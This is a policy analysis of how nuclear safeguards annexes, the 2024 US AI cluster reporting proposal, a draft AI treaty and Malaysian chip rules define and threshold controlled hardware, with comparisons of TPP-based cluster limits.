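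A definition based only on physical measurements would cover too much. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of 81 mm aluminium tubes. Their size and strength fell within the limits for a rotor tube, and the CIA argued that they were for centrifuges. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had wanted them for artillery rockets. The words "especially designed or prepared" are meant to exclude such tubes, but applying them requires judging what the maker or buyer intended. BIS's exemption for weaker chips not meant for data centres depends on a similar judgement.

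### An amendment procedure that nobody has used

Under Article 16.b of the Model Protocol, the Board can amend either annex "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts". "Open-ended" means that any IAEA member may take part, even without a seat on the Board. An amendment takes effect in every country's protocol four months after the Board adopts it, so all countries keep the same lists.

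The procedure was a compromise. Some governments wanted the General Conference, in which all IAEA members vote, to confirm each change, and others wanted every country with a protocol to agree to it. Opponents feared that either idea would make updates too slow. Belgium proposed the working group so that countries outside the Board could influence changes without having to ratify them.

Neither annex has changed since 1997, as far as the public record shows. Goodman and Stern wrote in 2023 that no one had formally proposed a change. The IAEA's web page for the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* lists only corrections from 1998.

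The closest attempt came in 2006, when IAEA staff suggested that a Board committee recommend a working group to review the annexes. The committee met six times between 2005 and 2007 and could not agree on any recommendation, so its failure is only weak evidence that governments objected to changing the annexes in particular.

The voluntary scheme was easier to update, probably because it bound nobody and the staff could take changes straight to the Board. Governments have more reason to be cautious about changing a binding protocol. Sevini and colleagues, who summarise a panel of safeguards specialists, mention a fear that new annexes would force countries to change their laws. British regulations, for instance, reprint parts of the equipment list as *Extracts from Annex II to the Additional Protocol*, so if the Board amended Annex II, the British government would presumably have to amend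 its regulations too.

The panel also noted that the IAEA's staff and its member states would each prefer the other to make the first move. The working group would normally decide by consensus, so a few determined governments could block a change. Mayhew fears that if the procedure goes unused for long enough, any attempt to use it will look political, even if the proposed change is technical.

### How far the lists have drifted apart

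The NSG added four items to its trigger list in 1997, the year the Board approved the Protocol. By the list's 2019 edition, the NSG had added ten items in total that do not appear in Annex II. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022), a study funded by the British foreign ministry, examines several of them. The table gives three examples.

| Equipment missing from Annex II | On the NSG's list since | Why the IAEA might want to know about exports |
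|---|---|---|
| Complete systems for upgrading heavy water | 1997 | A country that runs heavy-water reactors must upgrade the water itself or send it abroad |
| Systems for making uranium tetrachloride from uranium dioxide | 2000 | Electromagnetic enrichment, which Iraq used in secret, needs this compound |
| Special valves for centrifuge plants | 2007 | A country that builds such a plant must make the valves or import them |

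The two annexes no longer match on heavy water. Reactors that use it can run on natural uranium, and their spent fuel can yield plutonium suitable for weapons. Annex I requires a country to declare any place where it upgrades heavy water, but Annex II doesn't require the country that sold it the upgrading equipment to report the sale. The IAEA therefore cannot check the buyer's declaration against the seller's, which it can do for rotor tubes.

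The harm from these gaps is hard to measure. Mayhew describes the valve data as another layer in the IAEA's analysis of trade, and neither he nor Sevini's panel cites a secret programme that escaped notice because a seller had no duty to report an item missing from the list. The IAEA also has other sources, such as public trade data. If these suggest an undeclared purchase, it can ask the government for an explanation and, in some cases, request a visit. But an inspector has to suspect something before asking, and regular reports would arrive without any prior suspicion.

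Some of the old entries also cause problems. Annex II describes coolant pumps partly by an American engineering standard that has since been revised, so exporters may report too many pumps or too few. Nuclear-grade graphite has become much easier to obtain, and Mayhew thinks experts might decide that reports on it are no longer useful. A working group might therefore remove items as well as add them.

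Copying the NSG's latest list would not close every gap. Some newer methods of reprocessing spent fuel use machines called electrorefiners, which are not among the NSG's ten additions. Annex II also covers only physical goods, while the NSG controls related technology too. Sevini's panel nevertheless called matching the current trigger list "relatively low-hanging fruit", because the suppliers have already agreed on the technical descriptions.

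### A list that most countries did not write

Most governments do not belong to the NSG. At NPT conferences the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has complained for decades that suppliers place undue restrictions on nuclear exports to its members. It wants controls that all countries negotiate together. India, whose 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the NSG, is still not a member.

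These complaints are mainly about suppliers refusing to sell. They affect the annexes indirectly, because a government that distrusts the NSG may see an update of Annex II as a way to extend the group's rules to everyone. Mayhew warns that the perceived link between the two lists or the mistaken belief that the annexes control trade could endanger an update. The specialists on Sevini's panel looked for changes that countries outside the NSG could accept too.

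They reply that the annexes belong to the IAEA. Its Board, which includes countries outside the NSG, adopted the list in 1997, and no later decision by the suppliers can change the list. The working group may add an item that the NSG doesn't control or leave out one that it does. The negotiators also refused to put "especially designed or prepared" in the title of Annex II, which leaves the Board free to add equipment with civilian uses outside the nuclear industry.

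This reply is convincing as a matter of law, but less so as an account of who decided what the list should contain. The negotiators accepted the suppliers' list with little debate because experts had already discussed it elsewhere. The panel's advice on updating the annexes may not reassure outsiders either. The panel suggests that the IAEA's staff begin with informal talks among a small group of countries that mainly hold the technology, and bring in others gradually. That may be the quickest way to get sound technical descriptions, but it again gives the same countries the first say.

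The objection is weaker because most of the reporting under Annex II falls on countries that export nuclear equipment, many of which belong to the NSG. An importing country only has to confirm a delivery when the IAEA asks. A mandate to put location verification in AI chips would burden importers more, because the feature would operate inside their own data centres.

3A090 also has a narrower origin than the trigger list. One agency of one government wrote it, partly to restrict China, and no international body has examined or adopted it. A group of countries could copy the thresholds into a treaty and take control of later changes, as the IAEA's Board did. China would still have good reason to ask for a fresh review of the thresholds before accepting them.

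### Why a chip list would age faster

A list from the 1990s is still useful to nuclear inspectors because the equipment changes slowly. The rotor tube is not among the 12 technologies that Mayhew presents as case studies, and its description evidently still works. By contrast, at the growth rate in the Epoch study of AI accelerators, chips would become about 2,500 times faster in the 26 years between the Board's approval of the Protocol and Goodman and Stern's paper. A performance threshold that old would cover almost every computer.

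Nuclear equipment also has few uses. A rotor tube made for a uranium centrifuge is of little use for anything else, so a report of its sale is useful evidence of what the buyer plans to do. The same AI accelerator can train a large language model, forecast the weather or recommend films. A regulator can therefore infer much less about an owner's activities from a description of the chip, and may need usage reports as well.

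Few companies build centrifuges, and few can design or manufacture a leading AI chip, so a yearly declaration of chip factories, modelled on Annex I, would be manageable. Exports would be harder to track, because manufacturers ship millions of AI chips to buyers in many countries, and some of those buyers resell them. A quarterly report of every chip's intended location would be out of date much sooner than one for reactor parts.

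The Protocol is also less universal than a chip agreement would have to be. About a quarter of the countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements have no additional protocol in force, and a couple of those have substantial nuclear industries. The five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states choose which parts of the Model Protocol to accept. This works for safeguards because their main aim is to stop other countries from acquiring weapons. The United States and China are two of the five, and if an agreement on AI chips gave them the same choice, they could exempt most of the world's largest data centres.

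## Definitions written for the purpose: the 2024 US reporting proposal and a draft AI treaty

Drafters can also write a new definition to fit the duty they have in mind, rather than borrow an export list and then take control of it, as the IAEA's Board did. BIS did this in 2024, when it proposed that American companies report their largest AI models and computing clusters. The proposal did not use 3A090, BIS's own export-control category. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, also wrote a new definition in a 2025 draft treaty. Both texts set their main hardware threshold for a cluster of chips rather than a single chip, and BIS's threshold was more than 6,000 times as high as MIRI's.

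### A reporting duty for the largest clusters

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing the most powerful AI models or had very large computing clusters. BIS sent out a first compulsory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act that would have required regular reports. The act lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence.

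A company would have had to report if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquire, develop or come to possess a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, without sparsity, and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) between its machines.

The two thresholds fit together. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, a cluster at the limit would complete a reportable training run in:

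10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

BIS took the 10²⁰ threshold from the executive order and published no calculation behind it, but it changed the rest of the cluster test. The order had counted only machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 Gbit/s. BIS tripled the minimum link speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-site condition, so several buildings could count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. A company could still have stayed below the threshold by joining two large sites with a slower link.

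The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States, whether or not a chip had ever crossed a border. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

These companies would have notified BIS by email every quarter and then had 30 days to answer its questions. After a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS expected the reporting to take the companies a total of 5,000 hours a year.

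The topics that the regulation required BIS to ask about all concerned models, such as how a company protected its model weights and what its safety tests had found. The regulation required no questions about clusters, although the order had asked for each cluster's location and total computing power. BIS could have added such questions, but the required ones hardly applied to a cloud company that rented out a huge cluster and trained no models of its own.

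BIS said the government needed to know how many companies could build advanced models, and whether those models were reliable enough for defence work, because military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity products increasingly use AI. It also wanted assurance that the models could withstand cyberattacks and that foreign adversaries could not easily misuse them. BIS said the rule would spare small firms because few of them had access to so much computing power. A high threshold suits these aims, because a survey of the leading developers doesn't need to include a university with 500 chips.

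The Defense Production Act gave BIS domestic authority that export-control law lacks. The power BIS invoked covers reports, records and inspections, so it could support usage reporting by data-centre operators but would be a weak basis for requiring a manufacturer to put a circuit in a chip.

BIS also gave the public a month to comment before making any rule, which it seldom does when it amends 3A090. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds. Critics of such thresholds commonly argue that the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do.

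### What happened to the proposal

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since. A later administration could still use the Defense Production Act, but the revoked order contained both the instruction to collect reports and the original thresholds.

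The Biden administration had issued the current performance test in 3A090 less than two weeks before the order, and the Trump administration kept that test. Restricting China's access to chips had support in both parties, while reporting by American AI companies had become a partisan issue. This is only one comparison, and an act of Congress would have been harder to remove than an executive order. Still, a definition written for a new domestic duty lasts only as long as the duty has political support, whereas 3A090 would remain in force for export control even if a mandate that cited it failed.

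### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they used computation as the best available proxy.

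To enforce its limits, the draft treaty sets a threshold for clusters in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. The treaty uses BIS's formula, including the rule against counting speeds for sparse calculations, but none of BIS's categories or thresholds.

The draft treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). Chips count together if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Any one of these is enough, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by slowing its network, as it could have under BIS's proposal. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and aren't covered, but adding a third in the same building would put all 24 chips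 in a covered cluster.

Newer chips have more memory relative to their speed, so the memory test sets the lower limit for some of them. The table uses the manufacturers' memory figures.

| Chip | Most chips allowed by the computing test | Most chips allowed by the memory test |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 16 |
| H200 (141 GB) | 16 | 9 |
| MI325X (256 GB) | 12 | 5 |
| B300 (288 GB) | 4 | 4 |

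Scher and colleagues added the memory test to prevent people from training a large model across many small, unmonitored clusters. *Article II*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It book website, has no such test, so an owner could keep up to 16 H200s unmonitored, compared with nine under Scher and colleagues' version.

The two versions also round the H100's speed differently, which matters at the limit. The National Law Review gives each chip a TPP of 15,832, so 16 H100s total 253,312, slightly above the limit of 253,184 in Scher and colleagues' draft and slightly below the 253,440 on the website. The treaty body could prevent such disputes by publishing an official value for every chip model.

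### What the owner of a covered cluster must do

Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, each country would have to find every covered cluster in its territory and make sure it was in a facility open to inspection. A large data centre could stay in place under the same owner, but a smaller operator might have to move its chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries would also submit a register of the chips' type, number, location and connections, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

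Smaller groups of chips could remain outside these facilities, as long as nobody combined them into a covered cluster, moved them between sites to defeat monitoring, or used them for banned training.

Scher and colleagues think physical consolidation is the only feasible method short of destroying the chips, because current chips have weak security. They expect that developing hardware-enabled mechanisms to replace it will take another two to five years. Retrofitting existing chips might then take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Under this plan, the register comes before the hardware mandate and makes the mandate easier to carry out.

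### Why 16, and who could change it

The drafters set the limit at 16 mainly by calculating how long a training run would take on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the banned level. The limit would also affect almost no private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

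The draft treaty's limit looks extremely strict compared with the largest training runs. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take 16 H100s about 2,000 years using 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. With 64 H100s, it would still take about 500 years. A low limit helps guard against better algorithms, which let developers train an equally capable model with less computation each year, and against a determined group that could try to combine several clusters just under the limit. The draft also bans research that would improve the algorithms. If governments could enforce that ban well, they would have less need for such a low hardware limit.

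Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study and suggest the limit might have to fall to eight, the level that *If Anyone Builds It* called clearly safe.

A technical body would propose changes to the definitions, and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. If delay posed a security risk, the body's director-general could change the cluster limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This could be much faster than the procedure for the nuclear annexes, which nobody has used. But most countries would have no vote, and either founding member could keep an outdated limit in place.

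The emergency power suits a limit on training better than a limit on hardware, because a developer can stop a training run at once. If the director-general lowered the cluster limit to eight, a hospital with two eight-chip servers would suddenly need to register one or both, or move them. The draft allows 120 days for consolidation when the treaty begins, but sets no such period for clusters that a later change brings under the limit. The hospital could also move its servers and then have the old limit restored a month later.

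### The missing definition of a chip

A cluster threshold still requires a chip definition, because someone has to decide which chips to count. The draft treaty describes AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI, and includes graphics processors, the AI processors in laptops and other hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. It leaves a more precise definition to an annex that nobody has written.

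This makes the coverage much wider than the drafters seem to intend. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 48 to 160 PCs could match 16 H100s. Computers only need to be in the same place to count as a cluster. A university computer room with 107 gaming PCs, each with a 12 GB RTX 5070, would exceed the memory limit by 4 GB. About 700 recent laptops in an office building, with a TPP of 360 each, would exceed the computing limit.

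Some duties in the draft apply to "AI chips" without any minimum quantity. Read literally, they would require a government to give 14 days' notice before anyone sold a second-hand graphics card, and they would prohibit throwing away a broken one without supervision. The drafters presumably meant only chips in monitored facilities.

A minimum TPP per chip would solve most of these problems. With a minimum of 4,800, the main threshold in 3A090.a, neither the laptops nor the RTX 5070s would count. Scher and colleagues use a higher figure, one H100-equivalent, when they discuss which chip sales governments should watch. Either figure would work, though a smuggler could then build a cluster from chips just below the minimum.

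The treaty's rules for factories need a definition of a chip even more, since a finished chip is not yet part of a cluster. International monitors would track new AI chips from fabrication until installation, and countries would have to halt production at factories where monitors could not do this. The draft deliberately includes makers of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors can count memory stacks as easily as processors, so including them is workable here, unlike in a mandate for location verification.

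### Three cluster thresholds in H100s

The table compares the thresholds in the 2024 US reporting proposal and the draft AI treaty with the one in BIS's November 2026 export rule. The last column shows how long a cluster at the threshold would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Text | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
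|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (2025) | TPP of 253,184, or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 | 500 years |
| Export rule (November 2026) | TPP of 12,000,000 | 758 | 11 years |
| Reporting proposal (2024) | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | 29 days |

The thresholds are far apart because their drafters had different aims. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted reports from the few companies that could train the largest models. MIRI's drafters wanted to make even a medium-sized training run impractical outside a monitored facility. BIS says the 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The 2026 threshold counts the computing power available to restricted customers, who may use it to run models as well as train them, so it has no obvious link to a training run of a particular size.

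The three kinds of cluster also differ greatly in how easily a regulator could find them. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its building and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. A foreign government could therefore check much of what an American company reported under the 2024 proposal without inspections. Governments would need sales records, inspections and informants to enforce a limit of 16.

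Power use can serve as a threshold. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. That is enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. An outsider can estimate a site's power supply without knowing which chips are inside, but a power threshold would also cover data centres that do no AI work.

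Another option is to leave hardware out of the central definition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti worked on, would ban the development of AI systems above a computational limit. It would therefore regulate training runs rather than chips or clusters. This avoids arguments about graphics cards, but governments still need to decide whose computers to watch if they want to verify compliance.

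### How precision changes the count

The figure of 101,000 H100s assumes 16-bit arithmetic. BIS's 2024 proposal did not specify a bit length, and it counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so half as many chips would reach the threshold. The newer B200 can also use 4-bit numbers. Its speed at each bit length is the TPP of 36,000 given by the National Law Review, divided by that bit length.

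| Number format | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 101,000 | about 44,400 |
| 8-bit | about 50,500 | about 22,200 |
| 4-bit | Format not supported | about 11,100 |

A company with 60,000 H100s would have been well below the threshold if performance was measured in 16-bit arithmetic, but above it in 8-bit. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest that BIS meant the fastest format, but "for AI training" suggests only formats that developers use for training, which change over time. In 2024 most developers still trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, though some had begun to use 8-bit ones. BIS could have avoided the question by using TPP, which it had introduced into the export rules the year before. A threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would have been equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in either format.

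Chips with different TPPs can be about equally fast for some uses. The B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, roughly 50% higher than the B200's, because it performs 4-bit arithmetic faster, but the two chips have about the same 16-bit speed. Under the draft treaty's computing test, an owner could keep seven B200s unmonitored but only four B300s, even if they trained models only with 16-bit numbers.

The treaty's training limits count an 8-bit or 4-bit operation as a full operation, although TPP gives it less weight. A cluster at the computing limit that trains at half its peak speed would therefore reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about four years with 16-bit numbers, two years with 8-bit numbers and one year with 4-bit numbers, if its chips support those formats. If 4-bit training becomes common, the technical body would have a reason to lower the limit of 16 chips' worth of computing even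 if their TPP did not rise.

### Applying a definition for the first time

The 2024 proposal offered companies that were unsure about their clusters no equivalent of BIS's official chip classifications. BIS could have answered their questions individually, since at most 15 companies would have been involved. But the draft treaty would apply to many universities, hospitals and small cloud companies, which would need a calculator, a list of approved values for each chip and someone to rule on networks whose status is unclear.

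Its use of TPP would save some of that work, because manufacturers of advanced chips already calculate TPP for export and the figures are easy to add up. The network conditions would be harder to apply, because chipmakers and BIS don't classify buildings or internet connections. Two research groups with ten H100s each in the same university building would have a covered cluster, even if they had separate budgets and had never connected their machines. Someone would have to decide which group should register it, a question that doesn't arise when regulating export shipments.

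## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares nine laws, bills and treaties that used, adapted or passed over an export-control definition. A law binds at home if companies must comply even when they export nothing.

| Law or proposal | What it took from export control | Live or frozen | Who can change the definition, and how | Binds at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (bill) | 3A090 and related numbers, plus similar items | Unstated, probably live | BIS through its list; the Commerce secretary through exclusions | No |
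| Foreign-investment filings | The category and the licence requirement | Live | BIS, by a rule without prior notice; Treasury, by regulation | Yes |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (bill) | 3A090, plus BIS's thresholds as separate numbers | Category probably live, formulas frozen | BIS: the category at any time, the numbers after a long freeze | No |
| Outbound investment rules | The performance parameters of 3A090.a | Probably live | BIS through its list; Treasury by regulation | Yes, for investors |
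| 2026 chip tariff | TPP, with its own numbers | Frozen | The president, by proclamation | Yes, for importers |
| Encryption rules of 1996 | Nothing: these were export rules themselves | Not applicable | The Commerce Department, by rule | No, but they influenced domestic products |
| Nuclear Additional Protocol | The suppliers' equipment list of the mid-1990s | Frozen | The IAEA's Board, on experts' advice; never used | Yes, for some factories |
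| 2024 US reporting proposal | Nothing: it had its own cluster threshold | Own definition | BIS, by a new rule | Yes |
| Draft AI treaty | The TPP formula | Own definition | The founding members by consensus; the director-general for up to 30 days | Yes |

A hardware mandate using 3A090 would combine a borrowed chip category with a domestic duty to build a feature into a product, and none of the nine cases does both. The investment rules bind American companies, but a company complies by filing a form or declining a deal. The Chip Security Act could lead to new features, but only in chips bound for export, and exporters could satisfy it with audits. Under the nuclear protocol, governments use export descriptions to declare domestic factories, and nobody has to change the equipment. The cases are therefore much better evidence about borrowing a definition for reporting and registration than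 about borrowing one to require hardware features.

Drafters who borrowed a list usually changed it. The Chip Security Act's sponsors added exclusions and a clause on similar items, and Senator Banks added bandwidth figures. In one rule, Treasury selected items by BIS's reason for controlling them, and in another it used the performance parameters without the classification. The nuclear negotiators applied their domestic duty to only some of the equipment. The borrowed lists were a starting point, but the drafters still had to decide which products suited the new duty.

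The cases differ most in who decides whether a change to the export list should also apply to the duty that relies on it. For investment filings, nobody decides, so BIS's November 2026 rule created filing duties for Singaporean investors three days after its release, without any new decision by Treasury. For nuclear equipment, the IAEA's Board would have to decide, but nobody seems to have formally asked it to since 1997. Investors had too little warning and inspectors have an outdated list because no official has to examine each change and decide by a fixed date whether to adopt it. The Chip Security Act partly addresses this by requiring the Commerce secretary to "routinely" modify its definition, but only to remove products that are not for data centres.

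### Testing the category against a different purpose

Officials writing a denial list need to judge how much an adversary would gain from one more chip of a certain kind. That depends on what the adversary already has, so even a modest chip can matter to a country that makes few of its own. For a safety mandate, officials need to determine which chips could contribute to dangerous training or use, wherever they are, and which of those chips can carry the required feature.

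The table applies both questions to five examples, assuming that the mandate requires location verification and usage reporting.

| Example | Under export control | Under a safety mandate | Result of borrowing 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An H100 in a US data centre | In 3A090.a, but needs no licence because nobody exports it | Should be covered, and firmware could probably add the feature | Agreement; under-coverage if the mandate borrows the licence requirement |
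| An accelerator with a TPP of 10,000 that its designer uses only in-house | In 3A090.a, though perhaps nobody has classified it | Should be covered, and the designer can add the feature | Agreement on paper, under-coverage in practice |
| A stack of high-bandwidth memory | In 3A090.c | Should not be covered, because it cannot run a model or hold a key | Over-coverage |
| A cluster of 50,000 H20s | Outside 3A090 | Should be covered because of its total computing power | Under-coverage |
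| A Huawei Ascend 910C, made for a Chinese company | Meets the parameters of 3A090, according to BIS | Should be covered, but Huawei would have to build in the feature | Agreement on the chip, under-coverage where the mandate has no force |

The difficulty with the in-house accelerator is getting information about it. Its designer may never have published the chip's speed or told a customer its ECCN, so a regulator who waits for a sale will not learn that the chip exists. The law could require the designer to register each model before installing it. It would also need to require independent testing, perhaps by the laboratories that check H200-class chips before export, because the designer writes the firmware that reports on the designer's own activities.

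High-bandwidth memory belongs on an export-control list because a country that cannot make enough of it can build more accelerators with each stack it imports. A location-verification mandate could exclude this memory by adding "except 3A090.c".

The H20 cluster exposes a limit of judging chips one at a time. Each H20 falls short of the thresholds in 3A090, but together these chips match the arithmetic of many H100s:

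50,000 × 2,370 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 7,500 H100s

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in:

10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 148 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or about 39 days

A reporting duty could cover this cluster through a threshold on the operator's total computing power, but a duty to build a feature into chips would need a lower threshold for each chip. A TPP threshold of 2,300 would cover the H20. It would also cover gaming cards such as the RTX 5080, unless the legislature kept BIS's exemption for non-data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800.

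The export-control description works well enough for the Ascend 910C, which reportedly performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of about 12,500. But an American mandate cannot make Huawei add a feature to chips for Chinese data centres. It could forbid American operators from installing any chip without the feature, whoever made it.

These examples were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often the category would fail. They suggest that the errors in the category itself, the memory stack and the H20, are relatively easy to correct. The other failures concern who must classify a chip and which companies a government can compel, and a better description of the chip would not fix either problem.

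### The case for borrowing

Borrowing the export-control definition has advantages. Sellers of advanced chips already calculate TPP and keep classification numbers, while a new agency would have to write its own technical notes and persuade companies to apply them. BIS already has investigators, penalties and officials who answer questions about borderline products. With one definition, a manufacturer needs only one compliance process. BIS can also revise the definition faster than Congress could probably amend a statute. When Nvidia slowed the A100's link to produce the A800, BIS rewrote the category within about a year.

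The cases most strongly support the point about classification. Investment screening shows that even companies that export nothing can apply the categories. But a classification number only identifies the chip, not where it went or who uses it. Malaysia, which has become a large market for American AI chips, has had this problem. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of the importers.

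Colocation companies, which supply space and power for other companies' machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, according to Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). He also said that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A mandate for usage reporting would have to place duties on the tenant as well as the building's owner, and the export category doesn't help assign those duties.

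Existing enforcement is a weaker argument, because BIS's export powers do not let it impose a general duty on domestic chips. A legislature could give it that power, but would then be assigning a domestic task to an agency whose licensing decisions are politically disputed. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies over about six months (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). According to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the intended buyers.

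It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits. Agencies routinely consult companies about technical rules, and these talks concerned conditions of sale, which do not affect the description in 3A090. The talks are another reason to keep licence terms out of a domestic duty, but they are not a reason to avoid using BIS's formula or its technical staff.

A shared definition saves money mostly because it measures chips in the same unit, TPP. Once a manufacturer has calculated that its chip has a TPP of 5,000, it can compare that number with thresholds of 4,800 and 21,000 without further testing. It needs lawyers for questions such as whether the chip is "substantially similar" to another or meant for data centres. Congress may be about to reduce the saving, because the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, both in one defence package, define the same term differently.

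BIS can revise 3A090 quickly, but it has changed the category's performance test for processors only once and has never moved the H20 into it. Officials restricted the H20 by letter instead. A domestic regulator could respond to a redesigned chip more openly by adding that model to a published list. This would work better for reporting duties than for requirements to add new circuits, which manufacturers would need far longer to meet.

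### Whether other governments use the American categories

Malaysia has put a version of 3A090 into its own law. On 14 July 2025, its Strategic Trade Controller, a trade ministry official, issued a directive on exports, transshipment and transit of advanced AI chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, the directive's category 3U090 mirrors the scope of 3A090, including the exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not for data centres. Other categories cover computers and information-security products that contain such chips.

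The directive's annex contains its own product specifications, so it seems to be a fixed copy. If BIS changed 3A090, Malaysia's list would presumably stay the same until the Controller amended it.

Malaysia attached this description to a law about weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that an exporter must give 30 days' notice only if it knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may support activities related to such weapons. Read literally, the Malaysian directive does not require notice from a reseller who ships H200s to a Chinese shopping site that will use them to recommend products, whereas American law would normally require a licence for that shipment.

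The ministry described the measure differently in a statement on the same day. It announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily, *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). The directive applies to chips of any origin, but only where the exporter suspects a link to weapons. Rahmat Lim & Partners could not tell whether the ministry would also demand notice in other cases. The difference matters because a company that knowingly breaks the notice rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit.

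Malaysia's next step would be closer to a domestic governance duty. On 12 November 2026, Johari announced that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he expects companies planning to build data centres to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of graphics processors they bring into the country. He later told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that the duty would apply only to processors "subject to US export controls". The government hopes to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

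If the bill uses those words, Malaysia will have a live reference to American law in a duty on its own companies. The phrase has at least three possible meanings:

| Chip arriving at a Malaysian data centre | Falls under the EAR at all | Is in 3A090 | Needs an American licence for Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card shipped from the United States | Declare | Do not declare | Do not declare |
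| H200 for an American cloud company | Declare | Declare | Do not declare, if the exemption for American companies applies |
| H200 for a Malaysian company | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| Ascend 910C | Declare, if BIS is right about how it was made | Declare, judging by performance | Probably declare, on the same condition |

Johari probably does not intend the first meaning, since he told Parliament that the restrictions affect only the most advanced American chips. The third meaning could leave out much of the country's computing power, because the exemption would cover American cloud operators. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, described the largest cloud operators there as "generally western-dominated". The second meaning suits the government best if it wants to know how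 many AI chips the country has.

Malaysian officials have also had to ask Washington what BIS's new rule means. In late November 2026, the trade ministry had not yet issued an official notice about the rule because it was still seeking clarification. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Johari planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once he had an answer. Under the November rule, BIS will receive monthly reports on shipments to American companies in Malaysia. It will therefore have some of the information that Johari lacks, but a country does not automatically get such data by adopting the American chip definitions.

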